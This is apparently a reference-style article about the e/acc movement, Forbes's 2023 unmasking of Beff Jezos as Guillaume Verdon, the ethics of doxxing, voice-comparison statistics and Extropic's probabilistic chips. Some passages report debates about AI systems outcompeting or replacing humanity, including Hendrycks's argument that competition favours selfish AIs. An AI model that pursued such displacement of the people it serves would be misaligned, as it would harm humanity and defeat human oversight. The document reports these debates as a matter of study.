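# Forbes on effective accelerationism, Beff Jezos and Extropic, 2023 to 2025

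## Effective accelerationism and its pseudonymous founder, 2022 to November 2023

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose members want people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as possible and with little or no regulation. It began in 2022 among a few pseudonymous accounts on Twitter (now X). The best known was @BasedBeffJezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Its owner set out most of the movement's beliefs under the name Beff Jezos before Forbes identified him on 1 December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with a young chip company, Extropic.

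The label is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. Émile Torres, a philosopher critical of both camps, describes the background in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023). EA formed around 2009 and at first focused on global poverty. Many of its leading figures and funders later turned to longtermism, the view that humanity's survival matters enormously because most of the people who could ever live would live in the far future. Longtermists worry in particular that a badly designed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could kill everyone. Many want governments to slow its development. e/acc supporters call such people "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

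### The newsletter of May 2022

Early in the Covid pandemic, Jezos and a handful of others began talking in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, sometimes at three or four in the morning with perhaps twenty people listening. Many of them worked for large technology companies and were unhappy there. According to Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic account in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Jezos had trained as a theoretical physicist and spent three years working on machine learning at one such company. He quit in disgust, moved back in with his parents and took out a loan to start his own company.

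His co-founder, who posts as bayeslord, had a more political motive. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of a public conversation, bayeslord recalled a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the fragility of civilisation, which he read as recommending world government and total surveillance. Meanwhile, Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and EA donor, was building political influence. Bayeslord began to think it plausible that a small group with such ideas would end up controlling AI.

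The label first appeared in a newsletter of 31 May 2022. Accounts differ on who wrote the newsletter. The usual version credits four pseudonymous authors: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, which reproduces the text from screenshots, reports that @zestular, also known as "swarthy", published it alone. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, also credit the "original post" to Swarthy. Jezos later thought that Swarthy had coined the name too, when the group had decided to "troll" effective altruists. Most likely, the four shared the conversation and one of them wrote it up.

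The newsletter is a list of short theses. According to the list, humanity's overarching goal is to preserve the "light of consciousness". Technology and markets, together called "technocapital", are gaining power and nobody can stop them, and trying to stall progress has its own risks. E/acc aims to make a "technocapital singularity" more likely, roughly the point at which this growth runs away, so that consciousness can flourish afterwards. Jezos's opponents also believe one of the theses, that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life. If nobody can stop technocapital, it does not need supporters, yet another thesis, written in capital letters, is that humans have agency right now. The movement never quite resolved this tension.

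### From entropy to free markets

The theory came six weeks later in the *Notes*, which Jezos and bayeslord published on 10 July 2022. It begins with the work of the physicist Jeremy England on matter that some outside source of energy keeps driving, such as chemicals in sunlight. England's idea, dissipative adaptation, is that such matter is more likely, other things being equal, to settle into arrangements that absorb the energy and give it off as heat. He built on a relation that G. E. Crooks published in 1999:

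P(reverse) / P(forward) = e^(−ΔS)

Here ΔS is the entropy that a process produces in its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread into unusable form. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the relation with a billiard table. Friction slows the balls and warms the cloth. For the shot to run backwards, the atoms of the cloth would have to return all that heat in one coordinated push, which is extremely improbable. The more energy a process dissipates, the less likely it is to run in reverse. England extended the relation to compare the chances of two different end states, and dissipated work is one of four terms in his result.

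Up to this point the argument is physics, and the critique finds no error in England's derivation. Jezos and bayeslord then make the much larger claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence. This part is analogy, because England's work does not extend to economics.

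Jezos measured progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. A type 1 civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a type 2 all the energy of its star, and a type 3 all the energy of its galaxy. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, roughly one ten-thousandth of what is available on Earth. The *Notes* do not mention the scale, but Jezos has explained accelerating effectively as "climbing the Kardashev gradient". The scale is only a classification and does not imply that a type 2 civilisation is better than a type 1. Preferring the higher type is a value judgement, which Jezos and bayeslord justify by saying that climbing the scale follows the "will of the universe".

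Effective accelerationists then see AGI as the means, because they expect more intelligence to find and use more energy. One can accept this forecast while rejecting all the claims before it. Torres points out in the Truthdig essay that William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, also sees AGI as a possible cure for stagnation.

In the last step of their argument, the founders rely on competition for safety. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. They infer that regulators who suppress variety slow adaptation, and Jezos compared American states, which tried different Covid policies and learned from one another, with China's single national policy. On this view, many competing AGIs would hold any dangerous one in check. Torres likens this to the gun lobby's argument about good guys with guns. Bayeslord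 argued more carefully that if a few companies keep powerful models to themselves, the rest of society stays unprepared, and anyone who builds an equivalent for bad ends has a great advantage. Spreading the models early would let everyone's defences improve together.

That is a serious argument about security and does not depend on thermodynamics, but it may not hold for AGI. *Unpicking extinction*, a LessWrong survey of these positions, contrasts it with the work of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who wrote a point-by-point rebuttal of e/acc. Hendrycks expects competition among AI systems to favour selfish ones, which would lack the kinship and moral norms that have restrained people and would outcompete humans. Fisher's theorem does not rule this out, because fitness in the theorem means success at reproducing. Competing AIs might also fight each other and waste the energy that e/acc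 wants civilisation to use.

The physics also fails when the founders apply it to the whole universe. England's result covers systems that receive energy from an external drive, and the universe as a whole has no known external drive. Even on smaller scales, dissipation does not determine the outcome. Mercury absorbs and re-emits roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does, but it has no life. England warned in 2015 that the most likely result of a driven process is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

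Black holes are a worse problem. They account for far more entropy than anything living could produce, so putting matter into them would serve a goal of maximising entropy better than life would. The critique's author considers a civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and prevents two modest black holes from merging to protect an inhabited system. That one act would cancel more than three trillion years of the civilisation's own entropy production. When a reader objected that he had underrated trees as dissipators, the author granted that life might maximise entropy production on a planet under the right conditions. The physics seems to support no more than this, which falls well short of a cosmic destiny.

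Even if the universe did tend towards ever larger civilisations, it would not follow that anyone ought to help. Torres calls this inference a fallacy that any philosophy undergraduate would spot. Infant death was also a strong natural tendency, and people fought it. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor refusing to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

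In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a critic reports that e/acc speakers answer by calling resistance pointless, since anyone who fights the universe will lose. But if that were so, there would be nothing to advocate. Jezos has argued on Twitter that values come from culture, that selection acts on cultures, and that the values that survive will be those that favour growth. This may correctly predict which values will be common, but it gives no reason to think them right, and he admitted in the same thread that he was deliberately blurring the two meanings of "ought".

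A commenter on LessWrong read e/acc more charitably, comparing its treatment of entropy to Ayn Rand's treatment of money in Objectivism, as a strong sign of being on the right track though not good in itself. On this reading, the founders need a separate account of what is good. They have one, the spread of consciousness, but thermodynamics then contributes very little to their argument.

### What Jezos wants for humanity

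The most bitter dispute about Jezos, over whether he would accept the end of the human species, also centres on consciousness. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and fears that it could kill everyone, made the charge most bluntly in December 2023. In his interpretation, Jezos supports actions that he believes would probably kill all humans, and thinks the result would be good. Mowshowitz did not extend this charge to the whole movement. He wrote that perhaps roughly 15% of the people willing to put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorse the position, but this figure is his loose report of surveys and is weak evidence.

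Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the most prominent doomer, described Jezos as content so long as entropy increases faster than it otherwise would. He invited Jezos to correct him, for instance by saying that he expects AIs of almost any design to care about other minds and would change course if convinced otherwise.

Defenders respond by citing e/acc's own writings. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but the reason they give is that consciousness must move to non-biological forms to reach the stars. Elsewhere, Jezos and a colleague call the loss of consciousness in the universe the "absolute worst outcome". The *Notes* also dismiss the fear of "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but unconscious, arguing that conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage. Some defenders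 add that Jezos expects markets to keep AI benign, because a massacre would destroy value, and so does not expect extinction.

These passages refute Yudkowsky's description, since a man who regards the loss of consciousness as the worst outcome cares about more than entropy. They are a weaker answer to Mowshowitz, because a universe with conscious machines and no people would satisfy every one of them. Jezos also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", but this doesn't help much. He defines the risk that e/acc wants to minimise as risk "to life itself, as a whole", and by that definition conscious machines could replace humanity without causing a catastrophe. However, Mowshowitz's claim that Jezos thinks mass death *probable* goes beyond the *Notes*, which describe evolutionary "forks" from humanity and never mention killing anyone.

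The camps disagree less about giving up biology than about how the change happens. Yudkowsky's view does not depend on the survival of biological humans, and Toby Ord, another founder of EA, has written that keeping humanity forever as it is could squander its potential. One commenter on *unpicking extinction* saw nothing bad in humanity gradually turning into something else, but could not regard successors who had murdered their predecessors as worthy. Jezos and bayeslord leave that question open, and they offer no evidence for their reassurance about zombies.

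It is unclear how many of their followers cared about any of this. In *what is up with e/acc*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant describes most of the movement as apolitical people who like new technology and see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin. Another replies that many are openly interested in AI as humanity's successor. bayeslord publicly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, under the name "reliability engineering".

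### Powerful friends

The word "accelerationism" predates e/acc, and its chief modern theorist, the British philosopher Nick Land, had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. The *Notes* acknowledge the debt in a footnote. Land's outlook is much darker, and in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* he writes of a "brake failure", in which events outrun society's capacity to decide anything. In the 2023 conversation with the founders, the investor Marc Andreessen said that in Land's picture the techno-capital machine has goals of its own and has enslaved mankind. E/acc holds that the machine benefits mankind. "It's actually good," Andreessen said, and Amjad Masad, the founder of the software platform Replit, replied that this was the "effective" part of the name.

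Andreessen was still unsure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist. He made an economic case, arguing that growth had been too slow since the 1970s and that politics had turned into a fight over fixed resources. Jezos told him he had "nailed it". Within months Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, as did Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Asparouhova's New Atlantis essay attributes the appeal to the mood of the industry, which had endured years of public criticism and now saw some of its own leaders calling for restraint. In March 2023 over a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful AI systems for at least six months.

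Andreessen, whose audience was far larger than that of a late-night Twitter Space, followed with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He named "existential risk" among the enemies of progress and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Mother Jones reported that he also argued that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", which is close to Jezos's view that charity is a waste and the money should go to startups. Andreessen had a financial interest in this conclusion, since his firm had invested in dozens of AI companies.

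In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within a week, and three of the directors lost their seats. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says that "effective accelerationism" entered the mainstream at this point. Much of the press presented the affair as a battle between effective altruists and accelerationists, which the accelerationists had won. Torres reports that reading only as something "some believe". It fits Altman poorly, since he had asked for government regulation of AI. It is also a poor fit for Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman and called himself both a doomer and "basically e/acc" on everything except the attempt to build human-level AI.

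## Forbes names Guillaume Verdon, and the dispute over doxxing, December 2023

On the evening of Friday 1 December 2023, less than two weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI, Forbes published "Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's E/Acc Movement?" Emily Baker-White wrote the report, with a contribution from her colleague Alex Konrad. She identified the person behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a 31-year-old Canadian physicist. Kevin Roose of the New York Times repeated the name nine days later and credited Forbes with the identification, according to the summary in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023).

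This description of the article relies on independent accounts, the fullest of which is Mike Solana's furious essay *Thot Police*, in his newsletter Pirate Wires. As he quotes her, Baker-White described Jezos as a "provocative" account at the head of a movement "sweeping Silicon Valley". She called his ideas extreme and wrote that he wanted growth, technology and capitalism "at the expense of nearly anything else". She wrote that effective accelerationists think technology alone can solve social problems, without "messy human deliberation". She also described e/acc shirts and hats, and a party that the musician Grimes attended. The critics of the movement in her article included a Stanford professor, a scholar of accelerationism at the University of Chichester and a venture capitalist, who was left anonymous although the article named Verdon.

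Verdon also gave Forbes an interview, and he seems to have come across rather well. Deana describes him as a "gentle Canadian" who was in on the joke in *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, a newsletter item from the following week. He had worked at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects, and had funded his start-up with profits from NFTs, or digital collectibles. He admitted that his Jezos persona was over the top, partly because that is "what gets algorithmically amplified".

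### Verdon's version

Later in December, Verdon gave his own account in a long conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He first learned how much Forbes knew from his investors, whom the journalists had contacted. One reporter had made contact on a Thursday with incomplete information. Then, Verdon said, the reporters compared notes across the organisation and "had way too much". They told him that his identity was a matter of public interest. Solana, who obtained some of Baker-White's emails, reports that Baker-White and her editors had used the same phrase.

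Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos because, he said, "they had me cornered". Extropic was still operating in secret, and he had kept it, the Jezos account and his own name separate. Forbes had connected all three, so he also announced the company to get ahead of the story. The day after the report, he posted a photograph of himself under his real name, and The New Atlantis later reprinted it. Mowshowitz, who was no friend of Verdon's, thought that admitting everything, declaring victory and promoting the start-up was exactly the right strategy.

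Some people took the interview as consent to being named. Another journalist argued that Verdon had happily gone along with being unmasked, and Baker-White shared the post. Solana replied that Verdon had spoken under "extreme emotional duress". By Verdon's account, he cooperated only after the reporters had worked out who he was, which makes the interview poor evidence that he agreed to be named. Solana advised others in that position to say nothing, since without the interview Forbes would have had only an unverified name.

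Verdon's earlier career helps explain the secrecy. He studied mathematics and physics at McGill University in Montreal, then did graduate work at the University of Waterloo. He told Fridman that he had started out wanting, as physicists usually do, to describe the whole universe in a few equations, and had studied black holes and cosmology. He then lost faith in that project and moved to quantum machine learning, the running of learning algorithms on quantum computers, and contributed to TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for it. At Google X he could not discuss his work even with other Google employees. After about eight years in the quantum field, he decided that he had studied the very large and the very small but had missed the physics in between, the thermodynamics of fluctuating things such as gases and proteins.

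He left, sold his car, gave up his apartment and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors. He started the Jezos account around the same time. He wanted somewhere to try out ideas without having to answer for each of them, and had found that guarding his speech narrowed his thoughts. He also wanted readers to judge the ideas without knowing his job or record. He compared this to restarting a video game while remembering how to beat it.

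After losing his pseudonym, Verdon could hardly avoid public argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate him and, when Verdon objected to the terms, offered to do it live without a moderator. Verdon refused and accused Patel of promoting dubious cryptocurrencies. But he agreed to debate Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of AI safety, and later did so.

### How much a voice match proves

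Accounts agree that Forbes compared recordings of Jezos, who spoke often in Twitter Spaces, with talks Verdon had given under his own name, but they differ on how much this helped identify him. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* that Forbes "caught" him with voice recognition software. Deana credits "voice forensics and web sleuthing". When Fridman suggested that the match came mainly from audio, Verdon partly agreed, but added that the reporters had also gone through filings with the US securities regulator and his private Facebook account. Verdon was well placed to know what the reporters had found, but not the order in which they found it.

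The order affects how strong the voice match was as evidence. Forensic scientists express the strength of a voice comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if two recordings share a speaker than if they do not. Morrison and Enzinger explain in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (2019) why similarity alone is not enough. Two recordings with an average pitch of about 120 hertz are similar, but many men speak at that pitch. Two recordings at 70 hertz are much stronger evidence of a shared speaker, because few men speak so low.

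In their worked example, which uses simulated data, an unknown man speaks at an average of 99 hertz. Of the known speaker's recordings, 3.6% fall between 90 and 100 hertz, compared with 0.66% of recordings from other men. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 5.45. Fitting smooth curves to the same data, instead of counting recordings in bands, lowers the ratio to 3.12, so the result depends partly on the model. Automatic systems take dozens of measurements a hundred times a second, so they can produce far larger ratios.

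A likelihood ratio is still not the probability that two speakers are the same person. To get that, one needs the odds before anybody listened to the recordings:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To illustrate with invented numbers, if Verdon was one of about 10,000 people who might have been Jezos, the prior odds that he was Jezos would be 1 to 10,000. Recordings with a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 would raise those odds to 100 to 1. If documents had already narrowed the field to Verdon and ten others, the prior odds would be 1 to 10, and the same recordings would raise them to 100,000 to 1.

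When the evidence is weaker, the prior odds can determine the conclusion. In 2017 the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared the voice of a retired Russian general with that of "Delfin", a man on intercepted calls that investigators into the downing of flight MH17 had published. Bellingcat's *University of Colorado Denver Analysis* (2017) gives the likelihood ratio as 428, calculated against 42 other Russian men. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, that ratio would leave the odds at about 23 to 1 against a match, while prior odds of 1 to 10 would leave them at about 43 to 1 in favour. Catalin Grigoras, the centre's director, therefore advised investigators to weigh the voice together with other evidence, such as the general's rank, age and first names.

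These figures are easy to misread, and the centre does so in its own summary. It commits what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy by saying that Delfin was 428 times more likely to be the general than to be anyone else. That would be true only if the two possibilities had been equally likely to begin with.

In Verdon's case, none of the independent accounts gives a ratio. The recordings may not have been ideal either, since online call software compresses speech and lecture halls add echo. Morrison and Enzinger warn that such mismatches in recording conditions can make one speaker sound like two, or hide real differences between two people. The choice of comparison speakers also matters, because a French-Canadian accent might look more distinctive than it is if the software compares it mostly with Americans. Even under good conditions, the best automatic systems wrongly match about 1% of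 different speakers when tuned to miss the same share of true matches. A reporter who ran such a system over 10,000 strangers could expect about 100 false matches.

If Forbes used the voice alone to identify Verdon from many possible people, it needed very strong evidence or some other confirmation. If filings and Facebook had already pointed to him, a modest match would have been enough. Verdon then admitted he was Beff Jezos, which settled the question of identity but not whether Forbes should have pursued it.

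### Whether a name is enough

Many of the first complaints were about the word "doxxed". Solana and others said that Forbes had doxxed Verdon, and Solana complained that journalists prefer to say "unmasked". Fridman told Verdon he had thought doxxing meant revealing where someone lives. Recorded Future's *Doxing by Violent Extremists* (2024), a report from a security company, defines it as posting a person's identifying information without consent and "with malicious intent". By that definition, a newspaper that names someone for honest reasons has not doxxed them, whatever the consequences. Most of Verdon's defenders used a broader definition that leaves out motive.

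Users of X tried to settle the matter through Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's, and X displays the ones that earn a rating of helpful, as Poynter (2023) explains. The note proposed for Forbes's post, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), defined doxxing as publishing identifying information without consent and added that it is widely considered unethical and "in some cases criminal". At least one volunteer rated the note helpful on 2 December, but it is unclear whether X ever displayed it. Someone proposed the same text for a second post, where its status remained "needs more ratings", according to Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023).

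In a counter-note, also in Birdwatch Archive, one volunteer objected that although Forbes had clearly doxxed Verdon, nothing in its post was misleading. This seems right, because the proposed note was a moral complaint and Community Notes exist to correct misleading posts. Another note corrected a user who had implied that Verdon agreed to the interview before Forbes knew who he was, and Birdwatch Archive shows that a volunteer rated the note helpful.

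The suggestion that naming Verdon was a crime has little support. Verdon told Fridman he had thought doxxing was illegal until he learned that public interest makes a difference. In the United States, the First Amendment gives the press wide protection. Freedom Forum's *What Is Doxing and Is Doxing Illegal?* cites the 1979 Supreme Court decision *Smith v. Daily Mail*, under which the government cannot punish the media for publishing truthful information of public significance unless it has an interest "of the highest order". Home addresses are a harder case. *Free Speech and Doxing*, by the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer, discusses a ruling in which New Jersey's highest court upheld a law that lets judges and police officers demand the removal of their home addresses, even from news sites. It also notes that laws define doxxing differently or not at all.

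Solana thought the definition of "doxxing" didn't matter, because arguing about it draws attention away from whether people have a right to speak anonymously in public. He is mostly right. Publishing a home address does carry different risks from publishing a name, and the word "doxxing" sounds serious partly because people associate it with addresses. But a man can lose his privacy, and perhaps his investors, even if only his name is published.

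### Whether the public had an interest

Mowshowitz wrote a few days after the report that he had yet to see anyone defend Forbes, but Solana reports that Konrad defended the article on X. Solana does not quote Konrad's defence, but a strong one is not hard to construct, and much of it comes from Verdon.

Solana described Verdon as a man with little influence or power, who had 50,000 followers and had founded an early-stage start-up. But Verdon told Fridman that many executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about any move they might make. By his account, then, he had some power in an industry whose products affect everyone. Andreessen and Tan had also publicly associated themselves with the movement. The follower count alone would be a weak reason to expose anybody, but the case for naming him does not rest on it.

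Verdon also had a financial interest in the argument. As Jezos, he campaigned against AI regulation while building an AI hardware company that stood to gain if the industry grew quickly, and he spoke of a "synergy" between his two identities. Jezos accused established AI companies of backing regulation to keep out competitors, and of finding the fear of doom useful for that purpose. It is fair to question a company's motives in this way, but Jezos's readers could not question his because they did not know he had a company.

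Verdon answered that an idea should be judged on its merits. An argument against regulation is no worse because a founder makes it, and the *Notes* contain the same errors and insights no matter who signed them. But people also followed Jezos as a leader and trusted his account of other people's motives, and who is speaking matters for that kind of trust. A better objection is that Baker-White could have disclosed the start-up and withheld the name. Readers would have learned most of what they needed, although in such a small field somebody might soon have guessed who he was.

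Solana's broader argument was about everyone else who posts under a pseudonym. He pointed out that the American founders had argued in print under false names, and that in recent years people had suffered badly for dissenting openly on public health, crime and gender. He thought the article's real targets were Andreessen and Tan, and that it served as a warning to the anonymous posters around them. Verdon also said that his opponents now knew "where to apply pressure". There is little sign that anyone silenced Verdon, who was soon giving long interviews and raising money. It is unknown whether the other posters Solana was worried about became more cautious. Verdon's co-founder bayeslord has stayed anonymous, "luckily and hopefully forever", as Verdon put it.

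Fridman said one problem with protecting every pseudonym is that a single person could soon run large numbers of persuasive anonymous bots. Verdon answered that language models should also have freedom of speech and that people should hear them out. His reply was consistent, but it would leave readers unable to tell a movement from one person running many bots.

Alexander had faced a similar dispute in June 2020, when he was writing the blog Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names. A New York Times reporter discovered his surname, and the paper insisted on printing it as a matter of policy. CoinDesk (2020), which took his side, gives his reasons for objecting. He did not want his psychiatric patients to know about his life outside the office. He had received death threats, and someone had sent armed police to a regular commenter's home by making a false emergency call. He took the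 blog down, and the Times later published his name anyway.

Although he disagreed with Verdon about AI, he responded to Forbes by blocking Baker-White on X, promising not to link to Forbes for at least a year and saying he would never give an interview to any of its journalists. He wrote that people had excused the decision to name him by saying he had revealed his surname elsewhere and so was "asking for it". He said Verdon had done nothing of the kind, and hoped that even those people would think Forbes had crossed a line. This contrast is slightly overstated, because Verdon had put his voice on the public record under both names. Still, few people who speak at a conference expect software to connect them with a pseudonym years later.

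The best precedent for Forbes's naming of Verdon is an April 2022 Washington Post article in which Taylor Lorenz named the woman behind Libs of TikTok. The anonymous account reposted videos made by liberals, many of them LGBTQ, for a largely hostile audience. AllSides' *Was Libs of TikTok Doxxed by The Washington Post?* reports that the conservative activist Jack Posobiec called the article "doxxing and smearing", while Lorenz and others replied that an influential account accused of directing harassment at people deserved exposure. Fox News' *Washington Post publishes identity of ‘Libs of TikTok’ creator* quotes the commentator Alaimo, who saw no difference between Lorenz's story and any other exposé of "the people shaping public policy". An opinion piece, The Click's *Why Is It Hard for Journalists To Understand What ‘Doxxing’ Is?*, denied that Lorenz had doxxed anyone.

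Verdon's case falls between the two. The Times applied a general rule about names to a man who had specific reasons to fear for his safety and his patients, whereas Verdon reported no comparable danger. But Libs of TikTok held private individuals up to ridicule, while Jezos mostly attacked companies, public intellectuals and an ideology. Forbes's best reason for naming Verdon was his undisclosed business, which had no equivalent in either earlier case. It probably justified reporting on who he was, but it is less clear that it justified printing his name without first seeing whether disclosing the company would have been enough.

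The law would have protected Forbes in any case. *Thinking Outside the Dox* (2022), a paper on the First Amendment, uses the example of a leading candidate for office who may have misled voters about where he lived. Most people would call a story about that investigative reporting, though some privacy advocates might call it doxxing. Verdon was not running for office, so the comparison works only to the extent that leading a movement resembles doing so. The Independent quotes Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who had looked for allies in e/acc and found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Their absence makes the movement look less powerful, but it also means that reporters had little to cover besides its leading writers.

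### Nick Land and the charge of extremism

Solana's angriest complaint was that Baker-White had linked Verdon to white supremacy. He quotes her passage on "hyperstition", the idea that believing in a future helps bring it about. She wrote that Nick Land had popularised the idea, and described him as a father of modern accelerationism whom others had discredited "for his embrace of racism and the alt-right". Solana said that none of Verdon's posts supported the implication and that such an accusation could get someone fired.

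Effective accelerationism does draw on Land's ideas. Its founders acknowledge him in the *Notes*, and Verdon told Fridman that pessimism about technology is "hyperstitious". In the words Solana quotes, Baker-White did not call Verdon a racist. But using Land's theory of technology does not commit anyone to his views on race, and a reader who saw both in one sentence could easily connect them. If the article did not say plainly that Verdon's posts showed no such views, Solana had a fair complaint, though he overstated it. As for the risk of dismissal, Verdon told Fridman that a founder has no real bosses except his investors, and Forbes had called Verdon's investors.

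Mowshowitz objected to Forbes naming Verdon, saying that nobody should dox people, even people whose policies might kill everyone, and that those who do it should at least admit it. But he accepted Baker-White's line about growth at the expense of nearly anything else. He thought Jezos would explicitly endorse it, even to the point of human extinction. Verdon's published writings do not go that far on extinction, but Baker-White's phrase is fairly close to the priorities in the *Notes*. Mowshowitz and Alexander both opposed Verdon on AI, so their objections to the naming are harder to dismiss as loyalty to a friend.

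Solana instead described e/acc as "not even a movement", only a funny meme in favour of technology. Mowshowitz called this gaslighting, and pointed out that memes do not write manifestos or demand that people choose a side. Verdon's own account was closer to Forbes's. He told Fridman that he had thought it was partly his duty to start "a movement of viral optimism".

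## Extropic and its thermodynamic chips, from the 2023 seed round to 2026

On 4 December 2023, three days after the Forbes report, Verdon's company, Extropic, announced $14.1 million in seed funding. Kindred Ventures, a backer of Uber and Coinbase, led the round. Extropic (2023) lists among its angel investors Amjad Masad of Replit, Balaji Srinivasan (formerly of Coinbase) and Garry Tan of Y Combinator, a prominent supporter of e/acc, the movement Verdon founded.

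Extropic was not quite as secret as Verdon's account suggests. According to BetaKit's *Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic secures over $14 million*, The Information had reported that summer that the company, previously known as Qyber, was working on a chip to run large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

The announcement, which opened as an "incoming transmission from the future", disclosed little. Extropic wrote that engineers devote much space, time and energy to suppressing electrical noise, and that it would build a computer that used the noise instead. It called this "physics-based computing" and mentioned out-of-equilibrium thermodynamics. Like Verdon, his senior colleagues Trevor McCourt and Christopher Chamberland came from quantum computing, and the company said many of its staff had left that field because practical machines kept getting further off. SiliconANGLE's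 *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023) noted that Extropic had shared no more detailed technical information. The company had not published a circuit, algorithm or benchmark, though investors may have seen more.

### How to compute with noise

A program that generates pictures has to produce likely pictures often and unlikely ones rarely. In other words, it draws samples from a probability distribution. An energy-based model defines the distribution by giving every possible state x a number E(x), its energy, and making low-energy states more probable:

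p(x) ∝ e^(−E(x))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each state's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Physicists use the same formula to calculate how often a warm object is in each of its possible states.

The smallest interesting case has two bits, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, with energy E = −x₁x₂ at temperature 1. If the bits agree, the energy is −1 and the weight is e, about 2.718. If they disagree, the energy is +1 and the weight is 1/e, about 0.368. There are two states of each kind, so the weights add up to 6.172. The agreeing states account for 5.437 of that, so the bits agree about 88% of the time.

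With four states, anyone can do this on paper. But each extra bit doubles the number of states, and no computer could list those of a model with 50,000 bits. Gibbs sampling gets round the problem by updating one bit at a time, looking only at the bits connected to it. In the two-bit model the rule for the first bit is:

P(x₁ = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₂))

x₁ becomes +1 with a probability of 88% if x₂ is +1, and 12% if x₂ is −1. The sampler then updates x₂ from the new x₁ in the same way, and keeps repeating the two updates. Over a long run, the bits agree after about 88% of the updates, as the energy function requires. In larger models each connection has its own strength, and training adjusts these strengths until the low-energy states resemble the data.

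A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that makes this random update physically. Its output voltage fluctuates randomly between two levels, which represent the two values, and a control voltage sets how much time it spends at each. If the neighbouring p-bits supply the control voltage, each through a connection of the right strength, the network performs Gibbs sampling. P-bits with no direct connection can update simultaneously, so a chip laid out like a chessboard can update all the black squares together, then all the white ones.

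Extropic calls a chip made of such circuits a thermodynamic sampling unit (TSU). Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) bases its argument for the chip's efficiency mostly on wiring. Conventional chips use most of their energy moving data, whereas p-bits communicate only with nearby p-bits. The design relies on ordinary statistical physics and could work even if the e/acc argument about entropy and the universe is wrong.

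### From superconductors to silicon

Extropic gave its first technical account in a short "Litepaper", which TechPowerUp's *Extropic Intends to Accelerate AI through Thermodynamic Computing* (2024) covered in March 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors*, the company also showed a prototype superconducting processor and promised accelerators "many orders of magnitude" faster and more efficient than digital processors. Superconducting circuits work only at very low temperatures, which would make them hard to sell for ordinary computers.

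The next chip, X0, used standard transistors at room temperature. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* dates it to the first quarter of 2025 and describes it as a prototype that samples from simple probability distributions. Many earlier p-bits instead depended on exotic magnetic components that manufacturers have not yet integrated tightly with transistors. Existing chip factories can make a transistor-only design.

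On 29 October 2025 the company unveiled XTR-0, a desktop machine for experimenting with X0. Extropic (2025) describes it as a conventional processor, a reprogrammable digital chip (an FPGA) and two sockets for boards carrying TSUs. Extropic declared "the fundamental science done" and claimed to have designed the world's first scalable probabilistic computer, though XTR-0 itself was much more modest. The company has since shipped dozens of the machines and linked several into a cluster so that remote users could try "more than a handful" of its probabilistic circuits at once.

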